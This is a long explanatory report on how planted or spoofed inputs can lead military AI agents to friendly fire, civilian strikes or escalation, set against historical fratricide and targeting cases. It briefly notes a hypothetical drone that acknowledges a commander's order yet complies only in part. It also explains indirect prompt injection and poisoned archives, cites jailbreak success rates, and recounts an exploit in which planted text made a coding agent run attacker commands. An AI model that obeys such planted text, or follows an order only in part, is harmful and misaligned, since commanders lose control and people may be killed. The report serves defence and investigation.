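# Manipulated inputs to military AI agents: preventing, investigating and responding to friendly fire, civilian harm and escalation

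## How a false input becomes a military act

A military AI agent is software that reads information, plans steps towards a goal and carries them out through other software, with limited human direction. Armed forces use such agents, or are building them, to sort intelligence, propose targets, help run battles and operate in computer networks. An enemy can plant some of the information these agents rely on. A false report, a forged message or a fake radar track may lead an agent to recommend a strike on friendly troops, civilians or the forces of a country not at war.

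Staff who check identities and targets try to catch the false input first. If they miss it, investigators have to work out why the agent acted as it did, and governments may have only hours to decide whether they have suffered an attack, an accident or a trick. The planted input can be very simple. Much of the danger comes from the number of steps between it and the weapon, because the record of its origin can be lost at several of them.

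### What an agent does that older software did not

An agent is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to interpret and produce language. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) describes the loop that turns such a model into an agent. The model receives the operator's request and information about the situation, plans some steps, calls a tool (such as a database, a search or a piece of code), reads the result, and repeats until it has met the goal. It also keeps a memory of earlier steps and observations.

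Older command software needed data in fixed formats and conditions set in advance, such as raising an alert if something crossed a line or a battery ran low. An agent can take a new goal in plain language halfway through an operation, and it can interpret a fragmentary drone observation, a partly redacted intercept and a transcript of a commander's speech together. Davidovic argues that this ability to interpret loose material is a large part of what makes agents attractive for data fusion, the merging of many sources into one picture. It also lets an adversary try to manipulate an agent with written text, which is hard to do with software that accepts only numbers in set fields.

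### Where militaries use agents in late 2026

The United States has published the most. In June 2026, the Department of War announced Agent Network, whose agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds" (*DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*). The department says Agent Network does not itself select or strike targets. A defence intelligence official from outside the programme, speaking about agents in general, told Defense One that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026).

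Agent Network builds on work by Palantir, the company behind the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps. Every US regional command already uses Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) puts its users at over 100,000. According to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026), defence officials claim they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in 96 hours, about one every three minutes. They also say it processes some 6 million pages of text a day, which would take 12,500 people to read at a page a minute for eight hours a day.

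The officials' count does not show how much of the work a language model did, and *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, warns that people have misunderstood AI's part in the strikes on Iran. Maven is a large platform, and much of it is image recognition. Anthropic's model Claude is reportedly part of it, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways in *AI Decision Support Systems*. The role of language models is also unclear in Lattice, a battle-management product from the company Anduril. According to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026), Lattice is part of the shared data layer for the Army's new command system, but Davidovic finds no public evidence that a language-model agent runs at Lattice's core.

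Judging by commanders' public statements, cyber work is further along. In October 2026, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, described an "agent workforce" that helps to run, defend and attack networks. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that he said a human checks all of this work for now. But contract documents from his command describe a planned offensive tool that "must operate with minimal human oversight", according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026), which relays reporting by The Intercept. It is not publicly known whether a working version exists.

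Smaller units may be the next to get AI agents. According to a US audit summarised by the Azerbaijani news agency Report in *Pentaqon süni intellekti zirehli texnikaya və dəniz dronlarına inteqrasiya etməyi planlaşdırır* (2026), the Marine Corps is testing a network of agents for battalions and below, partly for use when they have lost contact with higher command. A unit in that position cannot call higher command to check a report.

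The public record on systems outside the United States is sparser and older. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025), whose data end in 2024, lists Israel's Lavender as deployed and China's ChatBIT as demonstrated. Neither entry shows that the system is an agent as this report uses the term.

### Four kinds of manipulation

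**Injected instructions** are commands hidden in something the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a code comment. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It works because the model receives its operator's orders and the document's contents as one stream of text, and may follow commands from either. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, considers today's models inherently unable to tell untrusted data from safe instructions.

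**False facts** contain no instruction. Somebody plants the claim that launchers arrived at a cement works last night, and the agent reads it.

**Poisoned stores are collections of material that an adversary has contaminated**, either the data a model learned from or the archive an agent searches for answers. In *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) distinguish poisoning from injection by timing. Poisoned training data changes the model before anyone uses it, while injection interferes with its reasoning afterwards. A poisoned archive falls between the two because it leaves the model unchanged, but the same bad entry can keep appearing in answers long after the adversary planted it.

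**Spoofed signals** enter through sensors and receivers. The agent receives a false position or identity as an already labelled track on a map, with no suspicious wording that could reveal the deception.

An adversary can combine false facts with injected instructions, and a poisoned archive may hold either. For the defender, the difference between them matters most. An injection filter searches for commands in places where only data belongs. "Enemy armour at the cement works" is what a patrol report ought to contain, so no filter can reject it on its wording, and somebody has to check it against what is actually there.

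A more obedient model would not help either. If an agent followed only its operator's instructions and was told to find enemy armour, it would still read the false report and put the cement works on its list, as a loyal human analyst would. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes this as a case in which the commander's instruction is authentic but the adversary has manipulated the agent's interpretation of it. *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, an Australian Army paper by Freestone, makes the point more generally. It treats all communication as an attempt to steer someone else's behaviour, so informing a listener is a kind of delayed command. On this view, an adversary who controls the facts an agent receives can direct it without giving it orders.

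Hidden text that tells an agent to ignore its operator shows, once somebody finds it, that an attack took place, but a false fact could equally be a lie or a nervous villager's honest mistake.

### One post, followed to the end

Rosen and Anderson-Samways sketch how a targeting agent might combine intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts by nearby civilians into a ranked list of targets for analysts. In an invented case based on that design, an account that claims to belong to a local resident falsely posts that army trucks have been driving into a food warehouse at night.

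Collection software copies the post into an archive with the account's name, the time and a blurry photograph. At this point a checker can still see that the account is nine days old and has posted about nothing else.

An analyst then asks the agent for likely supply sites in the district. The agent retrieves forty items, including the post, because its wording fits the question. Retrieval of this kind selects items for relevance without checking whether they are true.

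Next the agent condenses the forty items into a page, where the post becomes "local reporting indicates military vehicles at the warehouse". **This is the first step that hides the post's origin.** A reader can no longer see that the claim comes from one anonymous account and is nine days old. If the agent saves the page to its memory, it may cite the page in tomorrow's summary. If an allied liaison officer has also seen the post and written it up, the archive now holds what look like two sources. Speed makes these problems easier to miss. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, the Army's Capt. Ryan Hetrick says that one reporting agent cut a process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. That is a real gain, but a person may have used some of those minutes to ask where a claim came from.

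The agent now compares its summary with other evidence. A satellite image shows trucks in the yard, which seems to confirm the summary's mention of "military vehicles", though any food warehouse would have trucks. Davidovic praises agents for this sort of reasoning. In one of her examples, a drone, a foot patrol and an intercept give different sizes for a convoy, and the agent treats the disagreement as a clue instead of discarding the odd report. This helps when the sources are genuine, but it also makes the agent more likely to keep a planted report that other evidence contradicts. Agents can also ask for more data, and a drone sent over the warehouse at the right hour might show that the post is false.

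**The information's origin is lost again when the agent draws its conclusion.** The target list reads "probable ammunition depot, high confidence", but no document in the archive contains that assessment. According to MeriTalk, Garrett Lee of Broadcom made a similar observation at a Washington-area conference about an AI assessment that "no single document contained". He worried that such inferences could reveal secrets. They are also hard to check, because a reviewer has no single source to compare them with.

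An officer then sees the entry, with strike options and an estimate of civilian harm, and approves a strike. The estimate is also wrong, because it assumes the target is a depot with few people inside.

People disagree about how much that approval protects anyone. The Department of War relies on it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways reply that the system has already framed the choice before a human sees it, and that people under time pressure tend to trust such output. Davidovic goes further and argues that when agents do the fusion, human judgment has almost no effect on that part of the process. That seems too strong for this case, because an officer who could open the original post from the target list might well stop the strike. Each entry in Rosen and Anderson-Samways's sketch does show its sources, though an officer who saw only "local reporting" would have almost nothing to judge.

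Sahoo proposes that agents keep a link from each belief to its source, so that staff who discover a bad source can withdraw every belief based on it. He illustrates this with eight surveillance drones, three of which accept falsified sensor data about a high-value target. The commander tells them to disregard the data, and one drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. The commander then resets every assessment that came from the corrupted feed. Sahoo made up the numbers, and he reports no trial with working agents. In the warehouse case, the design would still let staff find what else on the target list came from that account.

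A false input can lead to a cyber action in fewer steps. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute gave coding agents a routine defensive task, checking untrusted open-source software for security flaws. Text planted in the software led an agent to run the attacker's commands on the defender's own machine. Reading the text was enough to trigger the commands, with no ranked list or approving officer in between. The documents on the Army's planned offensive tool describe agents that find further targets on a network, report back as little as possible and then erase themselves. If a false label led one of them to mistake a water utility's server for an enemy machine, investigators might have no record to examine.

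### How well models resist injected instructions

Researchers usually measure an agent's resistance to planted text by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the text demands. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the largest public contest of its time, in which participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 attacks succeeded, only about 3%. But when the researchers gathered the strongest attacks into a benchmark, nearly all the agents broke their rules on most tasks within 10 to 100 tries.

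Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety document published with the model in November 2025, shows the same pattern. On a benchmark of strong attacks, about 5% succeeded with a single attempt, about a third within ten attempts and over 60% within a hundred. Defences added to a model have done worse. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, tested twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

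Even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed, an adversary who makes many attempts may well succeed at least once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With an illustrative p of 1%, that chance is about 63% over a hundred attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one phrasing will often resist similar ones, so the true figure may be lower. But an adversary can easily make a hundred attempts against a system that takes in millions of pages a day.

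All of these rates are from 2025. Newer models have replaced the ones tested and may do better, and none of the tests used a military system with its own filters and staff. The AI Now Institute gives no success rate for its exploit, which worked against agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI despite their safeguards. The institute concludes that nobody should use such agents for national security. Its proof of concept shows that the attack is possible, but a conclusion that broad also needs evidence on how often the attack succeeds and whether other defences would stop it.

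A larger gap is that the tests don't check whether a model relies on planted false information, only whether it obeys planted commands. A model with a perfect score would still have put the warehouse on the list.

### Four explanations for one act

Suppose the strike on the warehouse kills soldiers from a neighbouring country who were guarding a food delivery. Their government has to consider four explanations, and the damage at the site would look the same under each. The striking state may have killed the soldiers deliberately. It may have made an error, whether or not an agent contributed. Its opponent in the war may have manipulated the system. Or a third party may have manipulated it, perhaps hoping to draw the neighbour into the fighting.

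Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a way to keep the four apart. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare two explanations at a time:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how many times more probable one explanation was than the other before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the same ratio after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the first explanation is true than if the second is.

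Suppose, using invented numbers, that investigators are comparing manipulation, by anyone, with honest error. Past experience suggests that error is nine times as common, so the prior odds of manipulation are 1 to 9. The investigators then find that a nine-day-old account was behind the warehouse entry. They judge that they would find something like it in half of all manipulation cases and in 5% of honest errors, because war zones are full of new accounts with bad information. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.05 = 10, so the posterior odds are 10 to 9. If those were the only two possibilities, the probability of manipulation would be about 53%, even though the account looks like proof.

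The liaison officer's report repeats the same claim, but the officer copied it from the post. Once the investigators know about the post, the report is about equally probable under either explanation, so its ratio is close to 1 and the probability should stay at 53%. If they instead count the report as fresh evidence with another ratio of 10, the odds rise to 100 to 9, or about 92%. Losing track of a claim's origin can therefore mislead investigators after the strike, in addition to the harm it did before.

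The discovery is also weak evidence of who planted the post. An opponent and a third party would be about equally likely to open such an account, so finding it barely changes the odds between them. It also doesn't rule out the striking state, which could have written the post itself as an excuse to hit the warehouse.

### What is on the public record

As of late November 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of an adversary causing a death by manipulating what a military AI agent read. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that the technical failures they list have appeared in experimental settings, and Davidovic says it is unclear how far militaries have taken the uses she examines.

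The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that this hasn't happened. The agents are new, their records are secret, and a state that had been fooled this way would have good reasons to keep quiet. A false input that worked would also look like an ordinary intelligence mistake to outsiders, and perhaps to the state itself.

The evidence therefore has to come from related cases. Experiments show what planted text can make an agent do. Incidents with civilian agents, such as the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by agents that nobody had told to attack anything, show how agents behave outside the laboratory. There is also a long record of cases in which those fooled or mistaken were mostly people. It includes friendly fire, strikes on civilian sites (such as the school in Minab, Iran), airliners shot down in error, staged border incidents, and cyberattacks disguised as someone else's.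 This record cannot show how often an agent would make the same mistakes, but unlike experiments, it shows real staffs acting on bad information with lives at stake, and it often includes a detailed inquiry into who knew what.

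## Keeping friendly forces identified when position data may be false

A false post can add a nonexistent target to an agent's list, and false position data can remove a friendly unit from the map, so that real soldiers or aircraft appear as an unknown contact. Armed forces guard against this in four main ways. They challenge an unknown contact for a coded reply, collect position reports from their own units, check the contact against the day's flight plans, and keep friendly traffic in agreed lanes. All four have failed without enemy interference, and the inquiries into those failures are a good guide to what an enemy might try to cause.

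### How a force knows its own

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is an automatic radio exchange. A radar site, ship or fighter sends a coded challenge, and a transponder on the friendly aircraft answers it. The oldest modes use short numeric codes that anyone who learns them can copy. Mode 4 encrypted the exchange. Mode 5, its replacement in the United States and NATO, uses a stronger cipher and ties each exchange to the time of day, so an enemy who records a genuine reply gains little by replaying it later. Mode 5 can also send the aircraft's position, and it includes a last challenge before firing that friendly transponders answer even when the crew has set them to standby.

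A valid Mode 5 reply is therefore strong evidence of a friend, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because a transponder may be broken, switched off, loaded with the wrong key or hidden behind a mountain. An adversary who can't forge a reply may still jam the exchange so that friends don't appear to answer, or capture a working transponder before its keys expire. Encryption protects the Mode 5 message but not the navigation receiver that supplies the aircraft's position, so if someone feeds that receiver false signals, the transponder will send a false position in an authentic message. Military receivers that use encrypted satellite signals are much harder to fool, though an enemy can still jam them.

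Position reporting shows where friendly forces are without anyone having to challenge them. Ground units carry trackers that send their location to a shared map, and aircraft and ships exchange theirs over data links such as Link 16, a NATO radio network. Each symbol on the map marks where a unit was when it last reported. If a tracker's battery dies or its signal drops, the symbol may stay where it was while the unit moves on. An adversary can cause the same error by jamming the reports, or move the symbol by sending false signals to the unit's navigation receiver.

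The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) explains that two documents govern planned flights. An airspace control plan sets out how aircraft enter and leave the battle area, and an air tasking order lists who is flying and what they are doing. Accidental errors usually come from late changes or from allies not having received the latest copy. An enemy who steals the order learns when an unexpected aircraft would look routine, and one who alters a copy can make a scheduled flight look unscheduled to anyone relying on that copy.

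Corridors are lanes with set heights and times. A damaged aircraft may take the shortest way home instead, or an air-defence crew may have yesterday's chart. Hostile aircraft can follow a lane after watching others use it. False navigation signals could also lead a friendly crew out of the lane while their instruments show them inside it.

### The Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two US Army Black Hawk helicopters flew from Turkey into northern Iraq, where American and allied aircraft were enforcing a no-fly zone. Early in the flight, the crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft used to direct other aircraft, had the helicopters on radar and were in radio contact with them, according to the investigators' chronology in The Virginian-Pilot (1994). After a stop at Zakhu, the helicopter pilots reported that they were leaving for "Lima", the code word for the town of Erbil. Stars and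 Stripes (1994) reported that the AWACS crew did not know what the code word meant and did not look it up.

Eleven minutes later, two F-15 fighters checked in to sweep the zone for hostile aircraft, and nobody told them about the helicopters. The Black Hawks' radios were still on the frequency for flights outside the zone, so their crews apparently heard none of the fighters' calls. The helicopter crews were also using the wrong Mode 1 code for the zone, and the AWACS crew had not corrected them, according to New World Encyclopedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*. Then the helicopters flew among mountains and faded from the AWACS's screens.

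The encrypted Mode 4 check should still have worked, but it failed too. The Air Force inquiry could only suggest possible reasons, such as a wrong code setting in the fighters or faulty equipment, according to the Wikipedia article *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*. The lead pilot then tried to identify the helicopters by sight. He flew past at about 450 knots, 500 feet above them and 1,000 feet to one side, while they were flying at 130 knots in a deep valley. He reported two "Hinds", Soviet-made gunships that Iraq flew. The F-15s shot down both helicopters and killed all 26 people aboard.

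GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's audit office, judged the inquiry extensive and noted its focus on command and control. The coded reply and the radio call were supposed to be separate safeguards, but both failed because the helicopter crews had not switched to the zone's settings for either. An adversary would look for shared weaknesses like this.

### The controller's own coordinates, 2001

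On 5 December 2001, an American air controller north of Kandahar wanted a B-52 to bomb a Taliban position. *"Friendly Fire" Deaths Traced to Dead Battery* (2002), by Vernon Loeb of The Washington Post, gives an unnamed defence official's account. The controller had worked out the Taliban coordinates on a handheld satellite receiver when its battery died. When he changed the battery, the receiver restarted showing its own location. He didn't know it did this, and he read those coordinates to the bomber's crew. The 2,000-pound bomb landed on his position, killing three American soldiers and at least five of their Afghan allies.

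The coordinates were accurate and in the right format, but they now marked the ground team's own position instead of the enemy's. IFF would not have helped, but anyone who had compared the target with the team's known position would have seen that they matched. Software can make that comparison with a fixed rule and no language model. The rule should require confirmation rather than block the strike, since soldiers about to be overrun sometimes ask for bombs very close to themselves.

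An agent that copies coordinates from a chat message into a strike request could mix up the two positions in the same way, by accident or because somebody altered the message.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence missile system that can carry out much of an engagement automatically. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The Ministry of Defence's accident summary, published in 2004, describes how several ordinary faults combined. The Tornado's IFF was not replying, probably because of a power failure. The battery had not loaded Mode 1 codes, and the equipment to link it to the wider air picture was still in transit from the United States. Patriot's software classed the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes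 in on radars, because its criteria for such missiles were very broad.

The crew believed the missile was coming for them and had about a minute to decide. The British inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. That is easy to see in hindsight, but if the missile had been real, waiting might have killed the crew.

The next day a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar and damaged it. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, writes that the operators had reacted to a false ballistic missile track, probably caused by interference between Patriot radars. When the unit made its launchers ready, the system was still set to fire automatically.

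A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Mode 4 had performed very poorly and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past as many as 60 Patriot units. Batteries may have detected friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare mistake was likely to happen eventually.

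### The F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

At about seven in the morning on 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war against Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake during Iranian air, missile and drone attacks, and that Kuwait had acknowledged the incident. General Dan Caine, the most senior US officer, also said that enemy fire was not the cause, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*.

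Neither government said in its early statements what had fired. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) gives a more detailed account from unnamed officials. One told The Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot launched three missiles, and another said this happened soon after Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, calls the single-pilot account uncorroborated.

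A video appears to show the F/A-18 close enough to its target for the pilot to identify it by sight. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) describes the video as probably genuine but unconfirmed. A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that a ground controller might have talked the Kuwaiti pilot into seeing what he expected to see, but said even that was barely plausible. Neither TWZ nor The Aviationist rules out a deliberate act.

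Iran has made two different claims. Reuters' *Kuwait shoots down US jets in friendly fire incident* (2026) reported that, on the day, Iranian state media cited the Revolutionary Guards as saying that Iranian forces had hit a US plane that crashed in Kuwait. That contradicts the official American account. In June, three masked men appeared on Iranian state television as the pilots of a low-level raid on a US base in Kuwait, and said that their attack had confused the Kuwaitis into shooting down the F-15Es. Binnie's report of the interview presents this only as their claim. It fits the official account of who fired, but Iran had an obvious motive to take the credit, and the dates don't quite match, since the men placed their raid on the second day of the war and the jets fell early on the third, Kuwaiti time.

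Investigators were checking whether the IFF worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew the planned routes and whether the two sides could communicate, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky*, a Czech article that draws on the Journal. The article also mentions possible interference from the many radars and jammers in the area. In late September, Valduga (2026) wrote in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that public information had still not fully explained the misidentification. The list in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still counted the jets as friendly-fire losses, based on CENTCOM's account.

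New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* draws a lesson about AI from the incident, but no public evidence shows that an AI system or a falsified signal played any part. If the Iranian pilots' story is true, a real air raid was enough to make an ally's jets look hostile.

### Ships that were somewhere else

Falsified positions are better documented at sea. Merchant ships, and sometimes warships, broadcast their name, position and course through the automatic identification system (AIS). AIS has no authentication, so a receiver cannot verify who sent a message.

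In June 2017, a ship's satellite receiver placed it at an airport more than 32 kilometres inland while it was off Novorossiysk in Russia. The captain contacted ships nearby, and their AIS positions put them at the same airport. David Hambling reported in New Scientist that year that at least 20 ships were affected. Their agreement did not confirm the position, because the same false signal had probably reached all of them. In *Above Us Only Stars* (2019), the research group C4ADS counted 9,883 suspected cases of satellite-navigation spoofing, affecting 1,311 commercial vessels.

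In June 2021, AIS tracks showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen leaving Odesa and sailing to within two nautical miles of Sevastopol, the Russian naval base in occupied Crimea. H. I. Sutton reported for USNI News that webcams showed both ships still in port at Odesa. This was a different kind of falsification, in which somebody invented the voyage and the crews knew where they were.

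A telephone call to HMS Defender would have exposed the false track, but the crew of a ship off Novorossiysk might have sincerely given the wrong position unless they had checked their receiver against radar or the coastline. A staff officer who suspects spoofing therefore needs to find out whether the false data came from the ship's own receiver or entered somewhere after it.

### When an agent merges the feeds

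Suppose that false satellite signals shift a friendly patrol's reported position by three kilometres. The patrol's tracker sends the wrong position to the ground map. A data link copies it to the air picture, an ally imports it, and a clerk puts it in the morning summary. The patrol's vehicles are actually at a bridge where no display shows friendly forces.

Suppose a commander asks an agent whether the vehicles at the bridge are friendly. The agent checks the ground map, the air picture, the ally's map and the summary, and replies that four sources agree there are no friendly units within two kilometres. The reply doesn't mention that all four copied their data from one receiver, so they count as only one source. If it also leaves out the age of the report, the commander can't tell that the position is 40 minutes old.

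Older software also has trouble with copied tracks, but an agent replaces four map symbols, which an experienced operator might have clicked on, with a confident sentence. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) also warns that every post running the same model could repeat the same wrong classification. The article is an opinion piece with an invented main scenario, in which an AI system marks an allied convoy as hostile with 92% confidence and an intelligence cell working from delayed voice messages stops the strike just in time. The voice messages help because their information hasn't passed through the faulty system.

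The article recommends that displays show when each sensor last updated and which allies contributed. That would help at the bridge if the display also showed that the four positions came from one tracker. An agent could help there by noticing that the patrol had apparently jumped three kilometres in a few seconds. It would be sensible to let an agent raise such doubts and stop a strike, but never to let it declare a contact hostile because no friendly unit appears nearby. An adversary could still create false doubts to protect real targets, so people would have to review stopped strikes quickly.

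### What a silent track is worth

In an illustrative case, an air-defence unit watches 1,000 friendly tracks and 10 hostile ones. Two per cent of the friendly tracks and all of the hostile ones fail to reply to IFF. That makes 20 silent friendly tracks and 10 silent hostile ones, so a silent track is twice as likely to be friendly as hostile.

If jamming raises the friendly failure rate to 10%, there are 100 silent friends and still 10 silent enemies, so a silent track is ten times as likely to be friendly as hostile. Bayes' rule gives the same result. The prior odds that a track is hostile are 1 to 100. On a normal day, silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.02 = 50, which gives posterior odds of 1 to 2. Under jamming, the ratio falls to 1 / 0.10 = 10, which gives posterior odds of 1 to 10.

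The number of enemies would have to rise from 10 to 100 before a silent track was even as likely to be hostile as friendly. Many crews would still be more suspicious of silent tracks during jamming, because jamming suggests that an attack is coming, and they may be right about the attack.

A second check, whether a silent track is in an agreed corridor, changes the result. Suppose 80% of silent friends are in these corridors and one of the ten enemies has entered one. A unit could then fire only on silent tracks outside the corridors.

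| Rule | Friends fired on, normal day | Friends fired on, jamming | Enemies let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire on every silent track | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| Fire only if silent and outside a corridor | 4 | 20 | 1 |
| Never fire on silence alone | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Under jamming, even the middle rule would have the unit fire on 20 friendly aircraft to hit nine enemy ones. The real result could be worse, because the table assumes that friendly aircraft that don't reply to IFF keep to their corridors as well under jamming as they normally do. If the jamming also disrupts satellite navigation, some aircraft will both fail to reply and stray from their corridors.

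### The checks, and what each one costs

Staff should first work out the last moment when a shot would still protect what they are defending. That determines how many of these checks they have time for, starting with the quickest.

1. **Repeat the challenge.** The unit tries every IFF mode for which it has codes, and asks another unit to try from a different angle. This takes seconds, but transmitting can reveal the unit's position, and a friend with a dead transponder stays silent.

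2. **Compare the contact with plans, corridors and position reports**, including the time of each report. This is quick only if allies exchanged the plans beforehand, and every extra copy is one more that an enemy might steal. A hostile aircraft in the right lane at the right time may get through.

3. **Ask somebody.** A controller can call the contact on the emergency frequency and ring the headquarters that would know about the flight. In 1994, a plain question to the AWACS about friendly helicopters might have saved 26 lives. The call may take a minute or more, and an enemy can hear a radio call or try to answer it.

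4. **Trace agreeing displays to their origin**, and count those with the same origin once. If the software has kept the links, this may take seconds. Otherwise an analyst may need longer than a fast aircraft allows.

5. **Go and look.** The former fighter pilot who spoke to Air & Space Forces Magazine places visual identification directly after a failed IFF challenge at long range. It costs fuel and time, and it brings the observer within reach of a possible enemy. The 1994 pilots did look, so a second observer should name the aircraft type before hearing the first one's answer.

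6. **Wait for a hostile act.** The same pilot says that a missing IFF signal is no basis for firing on an aircraft that is just flying along. Waiting protects the most friends, but it may give an enemy the first shot.

The person who requests a strike on the ground should also read back the target coordinates while somebody else compares them with every friendly position, including the requester's own. This check takes less than a minute, but soldiers under fire may not have that long.

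On 1 March, the day before the F-15Es fell, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, about 20 minutes after a loudspeaker had announced the all clear. According to The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report on the Army's review, radar never detected the drone. Identification checks therefore can't have delayed a shot at it. But an air-defence crew on duty the next morning would have had those deaths in mind when deciding how long to wait for a reply.

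## Checking that a target is not a civilian site

A building can stay on a target list for years, whereas an air-defence crew may have only a minute to decide about an aircraft. That leaves time to check the building, but the building can also change while everyone assumes somebody else has checked. In February 2026, American missiles hit a school in Iran that a US database still listed as a military facility. No source reports that anyone planted false data in this case, but it shows that one false record can lead to a strike on a civilian site. A record planted by an adversary would have to pass the same reviews.

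### How a building becomes a target

In the US system, targeting usually starts with a building's entry in a database of installations, which gives its coordinates and a category such as "naval facility". Analysts add satellite images, intercepted messages, informants' reports and open sources such as maps, news and social media posts. Staff check the building against a no-strike list of hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected sites. They choose a weapon and estimate how many civilians it might kill. A lawyer then advises the commander, who decides whether to strike.

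The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual updates. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, found that MIDB's replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Pentagon doctrine revised in April 2026 still names MIDB as the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists. If MIDB wrongly lists a school as a naval facility, the school can become a candidate target and also be missing from the no-strike list, and a reviewer who compares the two lists will find no conflict.

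The legal review has a similar weakness. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, attackers who doubt whether a school is in military use must presume that it is not. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but since 2023 its law-of-war manual has told commanders to presume that objects are protected unless the available information shows otherwise. If a lawyer's file contains only a high-confidence label identifying the target as military, the lawyer has no obvious reason to apply that presumption.

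Commanders can also order target vetting, which is optional under the doctrine. Officials look again at the intelligence, including new images and any disagreement about what a site is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign.

### The school at Minab, 2026

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The school was once inside the base's perimeter, but a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Livingstone (2026) in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that commercial images from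 2017 showed separate entrances, and that images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and children's play markings.

In 2019, an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. People familiar with the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that this tool had no link to the official targeting database, and the notes never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

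The New York Times had earlier reported that targeting officials were using imagery seven years out of date. That imagery would be about as old as the analyst's remarks, and newer than the commercial images that already showed a football pitch. If it was as clear as the commercial images, the officials could have seen signs of a school in it, so its age can't fully explain the mistake. Somebody may have looked at it expecting to find a naval facility.

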